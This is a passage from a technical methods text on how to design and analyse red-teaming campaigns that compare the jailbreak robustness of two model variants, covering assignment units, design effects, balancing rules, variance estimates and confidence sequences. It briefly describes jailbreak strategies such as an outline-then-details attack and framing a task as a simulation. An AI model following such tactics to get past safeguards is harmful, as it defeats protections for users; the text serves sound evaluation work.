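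Holding a prompt until it can be paired with another delays the response. Dziemian and colleagues collected 271,588 distinct attempts in roughly two weeks, or about 13 a minute. At that pace, a prompt would wait about five seconds on average for the next one. If both had to come from the same cell, and there were 200 equally common cells, the wait would be about 15 minutes, which is too long in a live exchange. A smaller campaign would have to use very few cells or set a time limit, after which a separate coin flip would assign the waiting prompt.

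### Later messages in a conversation

Treating each message in a conversation as a new prompt and assigning it separately would invalidate the comparison, even though it would give the team more prompts to balance.

Suppose an attacker first asks for an outline of a harmful procedure, then asks the model to fill in the details. Variant A gives the outline 40% of the time and variant B gives it 20% of the time. Once the outline is in the conversation, either variant fills in the details half the time. Without the outline, the attack fails. If each conversation stays with one variant, the jailbreak rates are 20% for A and 10% for B.

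Now suppose a separate fair coin flip assigns the second message to a variant. An outline appears in 30% of conversations on average, whichever variant receives that message, so both variants have a jailbreak rate of 15% on it and the difference disappears. Conversations that one variant starts and the other continues would not occur after either variant was released.

Balancing or adjusting for later messages causes a related error, even if each conversation stays on one variant. The type of the second message is a post-assignment covariate, because the assigned variant has already influenced it. Among conversations in which the attacker asks for details of an outline, both variants have a jailbreak rate of 50%. Among the rest, both have a rate of zero. An analysis that compares conversations with the same type of second message would therefore find no difference, although A is twice as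 easy to jailbreak, because the variants differ only in how often the attacker goes on to ask for details.

The number of messages, the technique used in the last message and the risk score for the full transcript are also post-assignment covariates. The team should assign the whole conversation to one variant when the opening message arrives, count it once, and balance only on what it knew at that point. In the student red-teaming study described earlier, about two-thirds of the adversarial prompts came after a reply, so treating every message as a new conversation would affect most of the data.

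### Signs in the data

To check for bias from the assignment rule, the team needs the assignment probability of every prompt and a risk score fitted to logs from before the campaign. After substituting the risk score for *s*<sub>t</sub> in the bias formula, the team can average (2*p*<sub>t</sub> − 1) times the predicted sum to estimate how much the rule has favoured one variant, at least for the kind of danger that the score captures. If the attackers are oblivious, this average should be close to zero.

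The sign of the average can suggest its cause. If A is weaker and attackers build on their successes, they tend to submit their best prompts just after A has received a prompt, when the rule favours B. This makes the average negative, and the campaign understates A's weakness. If attackers instead guess the next assignment and save their best prompts for A, the average is positive and the campaign overstates A's weakness. The effect of guessing should also be most visible among a few experienced authors, and should persist when the team compares only prompts that followed the same kind of reply.

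Before the campaign, the team can train a word-count classifier on replies from the two variants to test whether attackers could guess which one they are facing. If the classifier cannot tell the variants apart, most attackers probably cannot either, although Cho and Kim's results show that a better detector may still be able to.

With carry-over, a prompt's success depends partly on which variant received the attacker's previous prompt. To detect this, the team can take prompts answered by the same variant and compare those that followed a prompt to A with those that followed a prompt to B. In the two-prompt example, coin-flip data would show success rates of 44% and 32%. Another sign is a difference between A and B that changes from attackers' first prompts to their later ones, although improvement with practice can also cause this. Bojinov and colleagues propose a series of switchback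 experiments to test how long carry-over lasts.

At realistic jailbreak rates, comparing prompts by previous assignment has little power to detect adaptation. When the two-prompt example is based on the running example, the second prompt succeeds 4.7% of the time after A and 4.6% after B. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 395,000 second prompts. The second prompt is strong 23.8% of the time after A and 22.7% after B, and detecting that difference would still take about 45,000. Finding no difference in a normal campaign is therefore weak evidence that attackers did not adapt. Bather considers the difficulty of detecting selection bias a strong argument for preventing it, and recommends keeping every assignment probability at one half.

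## Assigning attackers or sessions instead of single prompts

A team can avoid most of these biases by assigning attackers instead of prompts. Each red-teamer gets one variant on arrival and keeps it for the whole campaign. Attackers then can't use what they learned from A against B, and nobody has a next assignment to guess. In the two-prompt example, this design measures the 16-point difference that matters for deployment.

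Attackers can still learn from each other. If someone on A posts a working technique in a chat group, attackers on B will try it, and the two jailbreak rates will probably move closer together. A red-teamer with a second account could also end up on both variants. Gray Swan's 2025 *agent red teaming* challenge allows one registration per person and forbids sharing successful attacks until 30 days after it ends. Gray Swan has similar rules for its whole platform. These rules reduce sharing but don't rule it out, and Gray Swan also runs a Discord server where participants talk to each other.

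Attackers may mostly reuse their own attacks. In their competition data, Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that had succeeded in at least three scenarios. Four of the groups each came from a single person. The largest contained 63 attacks that presented the task as a simulation, which together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Nine people contributed to the fifth group, though they may all have known the technique beforehand.

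People who work together should count as one attacker. In the public demo that Anthropic describes in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a team of two produced the first universal jailbreak.

### Sessions and periods

A team could instead assign each session (one conversation or one sitting) to a variant and let the same attacker test both variants over time. Follow-up messages then go to the variant whose replies prompted them, but attackers still remember what worked in earlier sessions.

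Another option is a switchback, in which the whole platform alternates between A and B. Attackers who share findings during a period all face the same variant, so sharing does no harm until the next switch. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the design to studies that alternated the diets of dairy cows because cows differ so much in milk yield. Red-teamers also differ greatly, but they carry what they learn in one period into the next.

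| Unit | Carry-over it removes | Carry-over that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session | Within a conversation | What the attacker remembers from earlier sessions |
| Period | Between attackers active at the same time | What attackers remember from earlier periods |
| Attacker | From an attacker's own work on the other variant | Shared findings and second accounts |

Periods have to be short enough to balance the variants over time but long enough for earlier effects to fade. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) calls this trade-off central to the design. Hu and Wager show that with fading carry-over, the error of an ordinary switchback shrinks no faster than in inverse proportion to the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error takes at least eight times as long, compared with four times if there is no carry-over. Discarding the data from a burn-in period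 just after each switch recovers nearly all of that loss.

Their result requires the effects of past assignments to fade exponentially, so a burn-in period does not help once attackers have found a technique they keep using. In Gray Swan's competition, successes against several models came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be because people discovered strategies and then reused them.

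*Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes switchbacks run on several units at once, so that both treatments are in use at any time. A red team could start half its attackers on A and half on B, then swap them later. This would balance the effects of changes over time, such as news of a new technique, but not the effects of what each attacker learned before the swap. Switchbacks suit production traffic better, if most users are new in each period.

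### The price in prompts

Prompts from one attacker tend to succeed or fail together. The usual measure of this is the intracluster correlation ρ, the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between attackers. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which the sample has to grow:

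$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of prompts per attacker. The 464 participants in Gray Swan's competition made about 585 attempts each. If each had faced only one variant and ρ were 0.01, the design effect would be 1 + 584 × 0.01, or about 6.8. The running example would need about 43,000 prompts instead of 6,280, which means 74 attackers with 585 prompts each.

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intracluster correlations (ρ) between 0 and 0.20. At a jailbreak rate of 4%, even a correlation of 0.01 implies that attackers' own success rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If a fifth of the attackers are experts who break either variant 10% of the time, and the rest succeed 2% of the time, ρ is about 0.03 and the design effect is 18. A team should therefore estimate ρ from its own logs before choosing a sample size.

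More prompts from the same attackers add little information. At ρ = 0.01, 585 prompts from one attacker are equivalent to about 86 independent ones, and doubling the number of prompts raises that only to 92. The equivalent number for one attacker never exceeds 1/ρ, or 100, so the team has to recruit more attackers instead.

Assigning sessions requires far fewer prompts than assigning attackers. If a coin flip assigns each session of 20 prompts and ρ within a session is 0.01, the design effect is 1.19 and the running example needs about 7,500 prompts. Prompts in one session often pursue the same idea, so ρ may be higher. At 0.05, the number rises to about 12,200, still less than a third of what assignment by attacker requires. However, assigning sessions changes what the experiment measures, because the attackers will have learned from both variants.

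### When a few attackers do most of the work

The figure of 6.8 applies when everyone sends the same number of prompts. In Gray Swan's competition, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Rutterford and colleagues give a design effect for unequal groups, which amounts to replacing *m* with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. This is the average number of prompts sent by the person who wrote a randomly chosen prompt.

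If the top 50 shared their 88% equally and the other 414 shared the rest equally, each of the top 50 would have sent about 4,780 prompts and each of the others about 79. The adjusted *m* would then be about 4,216 and the design effect 43. A less even split within either group would make the design effect larger.

The loss depends on how the analysis weights the attackers. The table assumes ρ = 0.01 and this most favourable division.

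| Effort and weighting | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal effort | 6.8 | 39,700 |
| Actual concentration, every prompt counts equally | 43 | 6,300 |
| Actual concentration, every attacker counts equally | 12.4 | 21,800 |
| Actual concentration, weights chosen to minimize variance | 11.7 | 23,200 |

The competition's 271,588 attempts would have been barely enough for the running example if all of them had gone to comparing just two variants, with every prompt weighted equally. The review *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* describes a comparison of the same three weightings, in which minimum-variance weights also required the smallest sample.

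Counting fewer prompts can improve precision. If the team counted only each person's first 200 attempts, it would discard 84% of the data, but the rest would give as much precision as about 20,700 independent prompts. That is more than three times the equivalent number for the full set with every prompt counted equally. However, the result would then describe attackers' early attempts, before they have had much time to learn.

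A few people also produced a disproportionate share of the breaks in the largest public campaign. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the 2025 agent red-teaming challenge, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate their policies. That is an average of about 900 attempts each, so the design effect at ρ = 0.01 would be about 10 if all participants made the same number of attempts. According to Gray Swan (2025), the top ten participants scored between 835 and 924 breaks each. They were about 0.5% of participants but had 14% of the roughly 62,000 breaks.

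The scoring probably understated the concentration, because a break counted only once per person, model and target behaviour. With 22 models and 44 behaviours, nobody could score more than 968. Five people tied at 924, which suggests they had broken everything they could. If a team comparing two variants used such a score, its best attackers might reach the maximum on both, and their results would show no difference.

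### Balancing a small number of red-teamers

Suppose 60 red-teamers take part, 12 of them experts, and the team randomly assigns 30 people to each variant. The experts will split eight to four or more unevenly about one time in three. Suppose also that experts break either variant with 10% of their prompts, the others with 2%, and everyone sends the same number of prompts. An eight-to-four split then makes two equally robust variants appear to differ by 1.1 percentage points, while the true difference in the running example is only 1.4 points. Having each person send more prompts would not shrink this error.

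Balancing can therefore remove much more of the variance here than it could for single prompts. Let *R*² be the share of the variation between attackers' true success rates that the covariates explain. If everyone sends *m* prompts, perfect balance removes this share of the variance:

$$R^2\,\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For single prompts, *m* is 1 and the share is *R*²ρ. If ρ = 0.01 and the covariates explain half of the differences between attackers, the share is 0.5%. It rises to 43% with 585 prompts per attacker, because averaging over that many prompts removes most of the chance variation in individual results. This reduces the number of attackers needed in the running example from 74 to about 42.

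The figure of one-half is an assumption, which a team can check by testing how well attackers' records before a past campaign predicted their success in it. Until then, 74 is the safer number to plan for. Rutterford and colleagues also report advice to leave stratification out of the sample size calculation because its benefit is hard to predict.

Minimization works for red-teamers as it does for prompts. In the example below, every red-teamer first attacks an older model in a short qualifying round, so that even newcomers have a past score. The table lists the imbalance in experience, then the imbalance in score. The rule assigns each red-teamer, with probability 3/4, to the variant that would leave the smaller imbalance.

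| Red-teamer | Imbalances | Probability of A | Draw | Variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Veteran, high score | 0 + 0 | 1/2 | 0.31 | A |
| 2. Newcomer, low score | 0 + 0 | 1/2 | 0.62 | B |
| 3. Veteran, high score | 1 + 1 | 1/4 | 0.47 | B |
| 4. Newcomer, high score | −1 + 0 | 3/4 | 0.55 | A |
| 5. Veteran, low score | 0 − 1 | 3/4 | 0.83 | B |
| 6. Newcomer, low score | 0 − 2 | 3/4 | 0.19 | A |
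| 7. Veteran, high score | −1 + 1 | 1/2 | 0.74 | B |
| 8. Veteran, low score | −2 − 1 | 3/4 | 0.40 | A |

Each variant ends up with four red-teamers, two with high scores and two with low ones. The five veterans split two to three, which is as even as possible. The fifth red-teamer went to B even though the rule favoured A, and the later assignments made up for it. In the example with 12 experts, a 3/4 coin that balanced only the number of experts would reduce the chance of an eight-to-four split or worse from one in three to about one in 30.

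If the analysis will count every prompt equally, the team should also balance on how many prompts each attacker sent in past campaigns. With 60 attackers, it can't balance many covariates well, so two or three are enough.

A rule that uses earlier assignments is much safer for assigning attackers than for assigning single prompts, because each attacker arrives only once. It can still cause bias if earlier assignments affect who arrives and when. For example, a participant who finds A easy might invite skilled friends, who would arrive when the rule favours B. Closing registration before the campaign starts prevents this. The team can then pair red-teamers with similar predicted success rates and flip a fair coin within each pair, which balances the groups better than assigning people on arrival.

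Rutterford and colleagues note that a paired analysis loses the whole pair when one member drops out, but that an analysis ignoring the pairing is valid and efficient in trials with a few large groups.

### Unequal effort and drop-out

The variant can affect how much effort attackers make. Suppose A and B are equally robust, and each gets six experts and 24 other red-teamers with the success rates above. Everyone on A sends 100 prompts. B's refusals are more discouraging, so its non-experts give up after 25 prompts, while its experts still send 100. The expected results are:

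| Measure | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total breaks | 108 | 72 |
| Breaks per prompt | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Attackers with at least one break | 89% | 52% |
| Average of attackers' own success rates | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The two variants are equally robust, but only the average of attackers' individual success rates reflects this. Variant B appears stronger by total breaks and by the share of attackers who succeed, but weaker by breaks per prompt.

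That average also fails if people stop because of their results. If attackers have a 2% chance of success per prompt and stop at their first success, their personal success rates will average 8%, because early successes produce very high rates. If attackers on A stop after a success and those on B continue, A will look weaker than it is.

The team can remedy this with a quota, counting the same number of prompts from each attacker, such as the first 200, and paying attackers for completing the quota as well as for successful attacks. Attackers who leave before seeing any reply can't have left because of the variant, so the team can exclude them. It should keep everyone else in the analysis and report how many attackers on each variant didn't complete the quota.

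Excluding people for what they did after assignment can create a bias. In Anthropic's demo, 13,960 users made more than 800,000 chats. To see how the system held up against experienced jailbreakers, Anthropic reported separately on the 339 users who passed at least one of the eight questions, who made more than 300,000 of those chats. This selection is reasonable for describing one system, but in a comparison, more unskilled people would pass the first question on the weaker variant, and including them would make that variant look stronger.

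Drop-out also reduces precision, and it does so far more when attackers leave entirely than when each attacker sends fewer prompts. In the Gray Swan calculation with equal effort, Rutterford and colleagues' formula for missing data gives a design effect of 7.8 if every attacker sends only half of the planned prompts. The design effect is 13.7 if half of the attackers send nothing and the others send everything.

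### Prompts, attackers or time to first break

*Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (Bugni, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two average effects for experiments that assign whole groups: the size-weighted effect, which gives every individual equal weight, and the equally weighted effect, which gives every group equal weight. The two differ when the treatment effect varies with group size. In red teaming, with prompts as the individuals and attackers as the groups, the size-weighted effect describes the total stream of attacks, and the equally weighted effect describes what an average attacker would achieve.

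The average effect per attacker and the average effect per prompt could easily differ. If a new safeguard stops casual attackers but not the 50 people who send most of the prompts, it will look effective when every attacker counts equally and nearly useless when every prompt does. The team should choose which effect to estimate before the campaign, but researchers often don't. Bugni and colleagues surveyed five years of such experiments in an economics journal and found that most papers did not state explicitly which effect they were estimating. In up to a third of the experiments, the analysis did not necessarily recover either effect.

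Their framework treats a group's size as fixed before assignment, but the number of prompts an attacker sends can depend on the variant. If every attacker completes the same quota, the two effects are equal and this problem disappears. Setting a quota and weighting attackers equally is therefore a good default for comparing variants. A team that cares most about persistent attackers can set a high quota and recruit more attackers of that kind.

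Time to first break is a suitable measure for safeguards that people rarely defeat. In Anthropic's demo, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, and four participants did so in the last two days. A team can compare how many prompts or hours attackers need to break each variant, and anyone who stops before succeeding still contributes the time they spent. This comparison assumes that people who give up were as likely to succeed soon as those who continue. If the attackers least likely to succeed give up sooner on B than on A, the remaining ones will make B look weaker than it is.

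The precision of this measure depends on the number of first breaks. According to a standard formula that Rutterford and colleagues report, a study needs about 71 first breaks across both variants to have 80% power to detect a halving of the rate at which attackers succeed. Anthropic's demo had four first breaks. Detecting the smaller difference in the running example would take about 270, each from a different attacker. Counting all breaks required only 74 attackers, so time to first break is a poor choice when the same people can succeed many times.

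## Estimates, confidence intervals and early stopping

If attackers are oblivious, a team that has balanced its prompts can compare the observed jailbreak rates of A and B without correcting the estimate, but the usual standard error is wrong. If attackers adapt, the team has to change the estimate too.

### Intervals after balancing

The usual two-sample formula adds the variance of A's rate to the variance of B's. That total includes the error from an unlucky split of strong prompts, even though a balancing rule has already removed that error. *Statistical Inference for Covariate-Adaptive Randomization Procedures* (2018) likewise explains that ordinary tests reject too rarely because such rules keep imbalance closer to zero than coin flips do.

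In the running example, the usual formula gives a variance of 0.157/*T*, but the true variance after perfect balancing is 0.139/*T*. The confidence interval is therefore 6% too wide, and a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 3.7%. With 5,570 prompts, the test would detect the true difference 76% of the time instead of 80%. In the earlier example with two equally common groups and much higher success rates, the interval would be 60% too wide and the false alarm rate would fall to 0.2%.

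*Inference in Experiments With Matched Pairs* (Bai, Romano and Shaikh, 2022) proves that the two-sample test has this fault whenever the covariates help predict the outcomes. In one of the paper's simulations, with 100 pairs and a real effect, the usual test detected the effect 4.8% of the time and a corrected test detected it 19.4% of the time.

Their correction works as follows. Let *D*<sub>j</sub> be the outcome on A minus the outcome on B in pair *j*, which is +1 if only A's prompt succeeded, −1 if only B's did, and 0 otherwise. Place pairs with similar covariates next to each other and group them two by two. With *n* pairs, the estimated variance is

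$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\overline{D^2}-\frac12\left(\overline{D_jD_{j+1}}+\hat\tau^2\right)\right]$$

The first bar is an average over all pairs, and the second is an average over the groups of two neighbouring pairs. The product is needed because we cannot tell from a single pair how much of its difference is due to chance. Two neighbouring pairs have independent chance errors, so the product of their differences is, on average, the square of the true difference between the variants for prompts of that kind.

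The 5,570 prompts in the running example form 2,785 pairs. In about 117 pairs only A's prompt succeeds, and in about 78 only B's does. The estimated difference is 39/2,785, or 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.50. The 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 2.38 points, compared with 0.36 to 2.44 from the usual formula. The neighbour term changes the variance by less than 1% here, so an ordinary paired test, which leaves it out, would do almost as well. The term matters more when the difference between the variants varies a lot between kinds of prompt.

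Morrison notes that the same variance estimate works for pairs matched on arrival. Li extends it to units that arrive in batches, provided that prompts are similar both within pairs and between neighbouring pairs. Neither kind of similarity is likely with many covariates, and in Bai's simulations the corrected test then often had a false alarm rate below 5%.

Some teams may want an interval only for the prompts that arrived. *A New Design-Based Variance Estimator for Finely Stratified Experiments* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) handles this case by leaving out the τ̂² term and subtracting the whole neighbour product instead of half of it. On average, the variance estimate is never too small, and it is closest to the truth when the variants differ by similar amounts in neighbouring pairs. The method also applies when a team pairs whole attackers. The outcome is then each attacker's total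 number of breaks divided by the average number of prompts per attacker.

For rules that balance within categories, Bugni, Canay and Shaikh (2018), in *Inference under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization with Multiple Treatments*, develop a variance estimate whose false-alarm rate is very close to the intended one. If each category splits evenly between the variants, the team needs only the observed rates. With *w*<sub>k</sub> for the share of prompts in category *k* and τ̂<sub>k</sub> for the difference in rates there, the variance is approximately

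$$\frac{2}{T}\sum_k w_k\bigl[\hat p_{Ak}(1-\hat p_{Ak})+\hat p_{Bk}(1-\hat p_{Bk})\bigr]+\frac{1}{T}\sum_k w_k(\hat\tau_k-\hat\tau)^2$$

In the running example, this correctly gives 0.139/*T*. The formula fails when categories contain only a few prompts. For designs that balance many features at once, Harshaw and colleagues derive intervals that hold at any sample size, but warn that these can be excessively wide when the design puts most of its weight on balance.

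### Rerunning the assignment rule

A re-randomization test avoids variance formulas. The team keeps the recorded prompts, their order and their outcomes, reruns the assignment rule with fresh random numbers, and calculates the difference between A and B under the new assignment. It repeats this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of runs, including the real campaign, in which the difference is at least as large as the observed difference.

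The test assumes that every prompt would have had the same outcome on either variant, so any other assignment would have produced the same recorded outcomes. The method suits minimization and the balancing walk, whose results follow no simple formula. It works less well for rules with little randomness, because rerunning them produces few distinct assignments.

Matched pairs need no simulation. Rerunning the rule only swaps A and B within pairs, which changes the sign of *D*, so the test is the exact version of McNemar's test. It gives a p-value of about 0.7% for the split of 117 to 78. Bai and colleagues prove that the test never exceeds its stated false-alarm rate, even in small samples, if prompts with the same covariates have the same chances on both variants. Two variants can have equal overall rates without meeting that condition. To test only the overall rates, the team should use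 the difference divided by its corrected standard error as the test statistic, because the test is again too cautious with the raw difference.

Attackers who adapt their prompts to earlier replies undermine the test, because a different assignment would have led to different replies and therefore different prompts. Rerunning the assignment on the recorded prompts is valid only if attackers would have seen the same responses from either variant, which is a much stronger assumption than equal jailbreak rates.

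Suppose A and B are equally robust, but A's refusals contain a hint that B's do not. An attacker opens with an ordinary prompt, which succeeds 1% of the time. After a refusal from A, the attacker sends a strong prompt, which succeeds 20% of the time. After a refusal from B, the attacker sends another ordinary prompt. If a matching rule always sends the second prompt to the other variant, the strong prompts all go to B. B's jailbreak rate will be about 10.5% and A's 1%. With enough pairs, the difference will be highly significant. This is valid evidence that the variants' replies differ, but a team would read it as proof that B is easier to jailbreak.

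### Weighting by the assignment probability

A team that still assigns adaptive attackers' prompts one at a time can remove the bias by recording π, each prompt's assignment probability. A prompt then contributes *y*(A)/π to the estimate if it goes to A, and −*y*(B)/(1 − π) if it goes to B. On average it contributes

$$\pi\cdot\frac{y(A)}{\pi}-(1-\pi)\cdot\frac{y(B)}{1-\pi}=y(A)-y(B)$$

This holds however the prompt depends on earlier replies, and even if the attacker has guessed which variant comes next, because the attacker writes the prompt before the coin lands. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* proves the result for outcomes that may depend on every earlier assignment. In the two-prompt example with a 0.8 coin, weighting recovers the true value of 0.10 for the prompts sent, but not the 0.16 that applies after deployment.

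The method fails if π is ever 0 or 1, so it can't be used with matched pairs, shuffled blocks or minimization without a coin flip. The matching rule in that example never sends both prompts to A, and weighting can't make up for the missing data. Probabilities close to 0 also make confidence intervals less reliable. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, simulated 200 units under a rule that increasingly favoured the option that looked better. When the smaller probability shrank like one over the square root of the number of units so far, 95% intervals contained the true value 94.5% of the time. When it shrank almost in inverse proportion to the number of units, coverage fell to 75%.

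Weighting also has a cost in precision. Take a prompt with the same outcome *y* on both variants. Its contribution should be zero, but it is *y*/π with probability π and −*y*/(1 − π) otherwise, so its variance is

$$\pi\cdot\frac{y^2}{\pi^2}+(1-\pi)\cdot\frac{y^2}{(1-\pi)^2}=\frac{y^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

This variance is smallest at π = ½, where it equals 4*y*². Each contribution's error averages zero given the past, so errors on different prompts are uncorrelated and their variances add. Balancing reduces error because an error on one prompt tends to cancel an error on a similar earlier one. Weighting removes that cancellation, which leaves the equivalent of a coin-flip experiment with assignment probabilities unnecessarily far from ½.

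The table shows the cost in the running example for a rule that favours each variant equally often and always by the same amount.

| Assignment probability | Variance relative to a fair coin | Prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 6,550 |
| 2/3 or 1/3 | 1.13 | 7,370 |
| 3/4 or 1/4 | 1.33 | 8,740 |
| 9/10 or 1/10 | 2.78 | 18,200 |

With oblivious attackers and no weighting, perfect balancing needed 5,570. The balancing walk tilts the coin so little that it loses only about 2% compared with a fair coin, but it also gains nothing. *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) proves that weighted estimates are approximately normal under Efron's biased coin, so confidence intervals can be computed for them. A team that expects to need weighted estimates should use a fair coin instead.

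### Recovering precision with predictions

With a fair coin, the team can get the lost precision back by predicting each outcome. Before assigning a prompt, it predicts the chance *m*<sub>A</sub> that the prompt will break A and the chance *m*<sub>B</sub> that it will break B. The contribution to the estimate becomes

$$m_A-m_B+\frac{y-m_A}{0.5}\ \text{ on A,}\qquad m_A-m_B-\frac{y-m_B}{0.5}\ \text{ on B}$$

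The predictions cancel when averaged over the coin flip, leaving *y*(A) − *y*(B), so bad predictions add noise but no bias. Good predictions shrink the numbers that the coin flip multiplies. If the predictions for a strong prompt are 20% on A and 15% on B, a success on A contributes 0.05 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.65 and a failure on A contributes −0.35. Without predictions, these contributions would be 2 and 0.

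| Prediction | Variance × *T* | Prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.164 | 6,550 |
| Each variant's overall rate | 0.157 | 6,280 |
| Rate for strong or for other prompts | 0.139 | 5,570 |

The last row equals the best that balancing can achieve. These figures assume that the team knows the rates. If the team instead predicts the result of each strong prompt using the average over earlier strong prompts on the same variant, errors in the averages raise the variance for strong prompts by less than 1% over the campaign.

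The predictions must use only earlier prompts and what the team knew about the current prompt before assigning it. An adaptive attacker's later prompts depend on how the current one was assigned, so predictions from a model fitted to them would depend on the coin flip and would no longer cancel. Even if the attacker doesn't adapt, a flexible model fitted to all the data partly memorises each outcome it is supposed to predict.

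Li and Zhao demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated units assigned by coin flip. When they fitted a random forest, a flexible prediction method, to all units, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 69% of the time. When they fitted it only to earlier units, coverage rose to 97%, and the intervals averaged about a third of the length of those without predictions. Their outcomes were far more predictable than jailbreaks, so a red team should not expect such short intervals. Their theory treats the units as fixed in advance, which allows for drift in the mix of prompts but not for attackers who react. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* covers attackers who do, and it also allows predictions.

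This approach allows a wider choice of covariates. When a fair coin assigns the variants, predictions can safely use an author's running success rate, even though balancing on it is unsafe. They can also use the last reply the author received and the variant that gave it. For adaptive attackers, these may be the most useful predictors a team has.

Li and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Semiparametric Efficiency in Sequential Experiments*, prove a limit on precision for any sequential design that doesn't use information from the future. The limit depends only on the average probability of assigning each kind of prompt to each variant, not on other details such as how the rule balances assignments or responds to the past. A fair coin and a balancing rule that splits each kind of prompt evenly therefore have the same limit.

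Li and Simchi-Levi show that either prediction or balancing can reach it. For a difference in averages, the prediction method works with almost any rate of improvement in the predictions as data accumulate. Balancing needs no outcome model in the final estimate, but in their design the remaining imbalance shrinks very slowly when there are many covariates. By their bound, halving the imbalance takes 32 times as many units with one covariate and about 16,000 times as many with ten. Both results assume independent units from one population, so neither shows what is optimal against adaptive attackers. Still, they leave little reason to accept the risks of a tilted coin in the hope of extra precision.

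### Looking at the results early

A team running a live campaign will want to watch the results and stop once the answer is clear. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at a single time fixed in advance. If the team checks it repeatedly and stops as soon as it excludes zero, each check adds to the chance of a false alarm. In a simulation in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences*, a test at the 10% level, repeated after every observation, produced a false alarm within 500 observations in 70% of runs.

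A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment, that *all* contain the true value with 95% probability. The team can then look whenever it likes and stop for any reason. Under fair coin flips, each break adds (1/0.5)² = 4 to a running total *S*, so *S* is four times the number of breaks seen on both variants. After *t* prompts, the half-width of the interval is

$$\frac1t\sqrt{\frac{S\eta^2+1}{\eta^2}\,\ln\frac{S\eta^2+1}{\alpha^2}}$$

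where α is 0.05 and η is a constant that the team chooses beforehand. It decides at what value of *S* the interval will be narrowest compared with an ordinary one.

Suppose the team in the running example plans for 6,280 prompts and expects about 258 breaks, which would bring *S* to 1,032. The best η is then 0.089. If A has 151 breaks and B has 107 at the end, the estimated difference is 1.40 points and the half-width is 1.55. The interval runs from −0.15 to 2.95 and includes zero, whereas an ordinary interval for the same estimate would run from 0.4 to 2.4. Adding predictions based on prompt strength narrows the half-width to about 1.43, but the interval still barely includes zero. Without predictions, the campaign would have at least an even chance of stopping by about 7,700 prompts.

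The confidence sequence is worth using when the difference turns out to be larger than planned for. If A's jailbreak rate were 10% and B's 2%, the same sequence would have at least an even chance of excluding zero by about 510 prompts, a twelfth of the planned number. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* reports that its method would have stopped a Netflix experiment with 30,000 people after the first 100.

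The examples in that paper use the η that makes the interval narrowest at the tenth observation, because early intervals are the widest. With jailbreaks this rare, the same choice would raise the final half-width from 1.55 to about 1.95 points.

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) describes the trade-off in general terms. Normal intervals are narrower but valid only at a preset end point, while confidence sequences allow stopping at any time. Better methods have since reduced the difference in width. Cook, Mishler and Ramdas (2023), in *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, combine weighting with predictions to get considerably tighter sequences. Poor predictions only make the sequences wider, as with a single interval. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) proves that coverage holds for any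 predictions made from past data and suggests the average of past outcomes as a reasonable prediction. The calculations are light enough for routine use, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) derives a version that needs only the size, mean and variance of each group.

Stopping early also changes what the team has measured. The interval always refers to the average difference over the prompts sent so far, and early prompts come from attackers who have learned little. In Anthropic's public demo, the only complete successes came in the last two days. A team whose model must withstand persistent attackers should therefore set a minimum duration and keep testing until then, even if the confidence sequence excludes zero on the first day.

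### Few breaks or none

All the formulas above rely on large-sample approximations, which fail when breaks are very rare. With no breaks, *S* is zero and the width of the confidence sequence depends only on η and the number of prompts.

If a fair coin assigned the prompts, the team can use an exact test. If each prompt, once written, is equally likely to break either variant, then any break is equally likely to have come from A or B, whatever the attacker learned beforehand. If the team decides in advance to stop at a certain number of breaks, the number on A has the same distribution as the number of heads in that many fair coin flips. Unlike the re-randomization test, this test doesn't require the two variants to give the same replies. The team has to fix the number of breaks, not the number of prompts, because adaptive attackers can make the total number of breaks depend on earlier assignments.

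With five breaks on A and none on B, the two-sided p-value is 6.3%. With six on A and none on B, it is 3.1%. A team therefore needs at least six breaks before it can call a difference significant at the 5% level, however many prompts it has sent. Even with six against none, it learns little about the size of the difference, because the exact 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates starts at 1.2 and has no upper limit.

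The same calculation, adjusted for unequal numbers of queries, applies to Anthropic's comparison of 13 vulnerabilities with 2. It assumes that the vulnerabilities are independent, which is a generous assumption. The exact interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 0.5 to 19, while the normal approximation had an upper limit of about 9.

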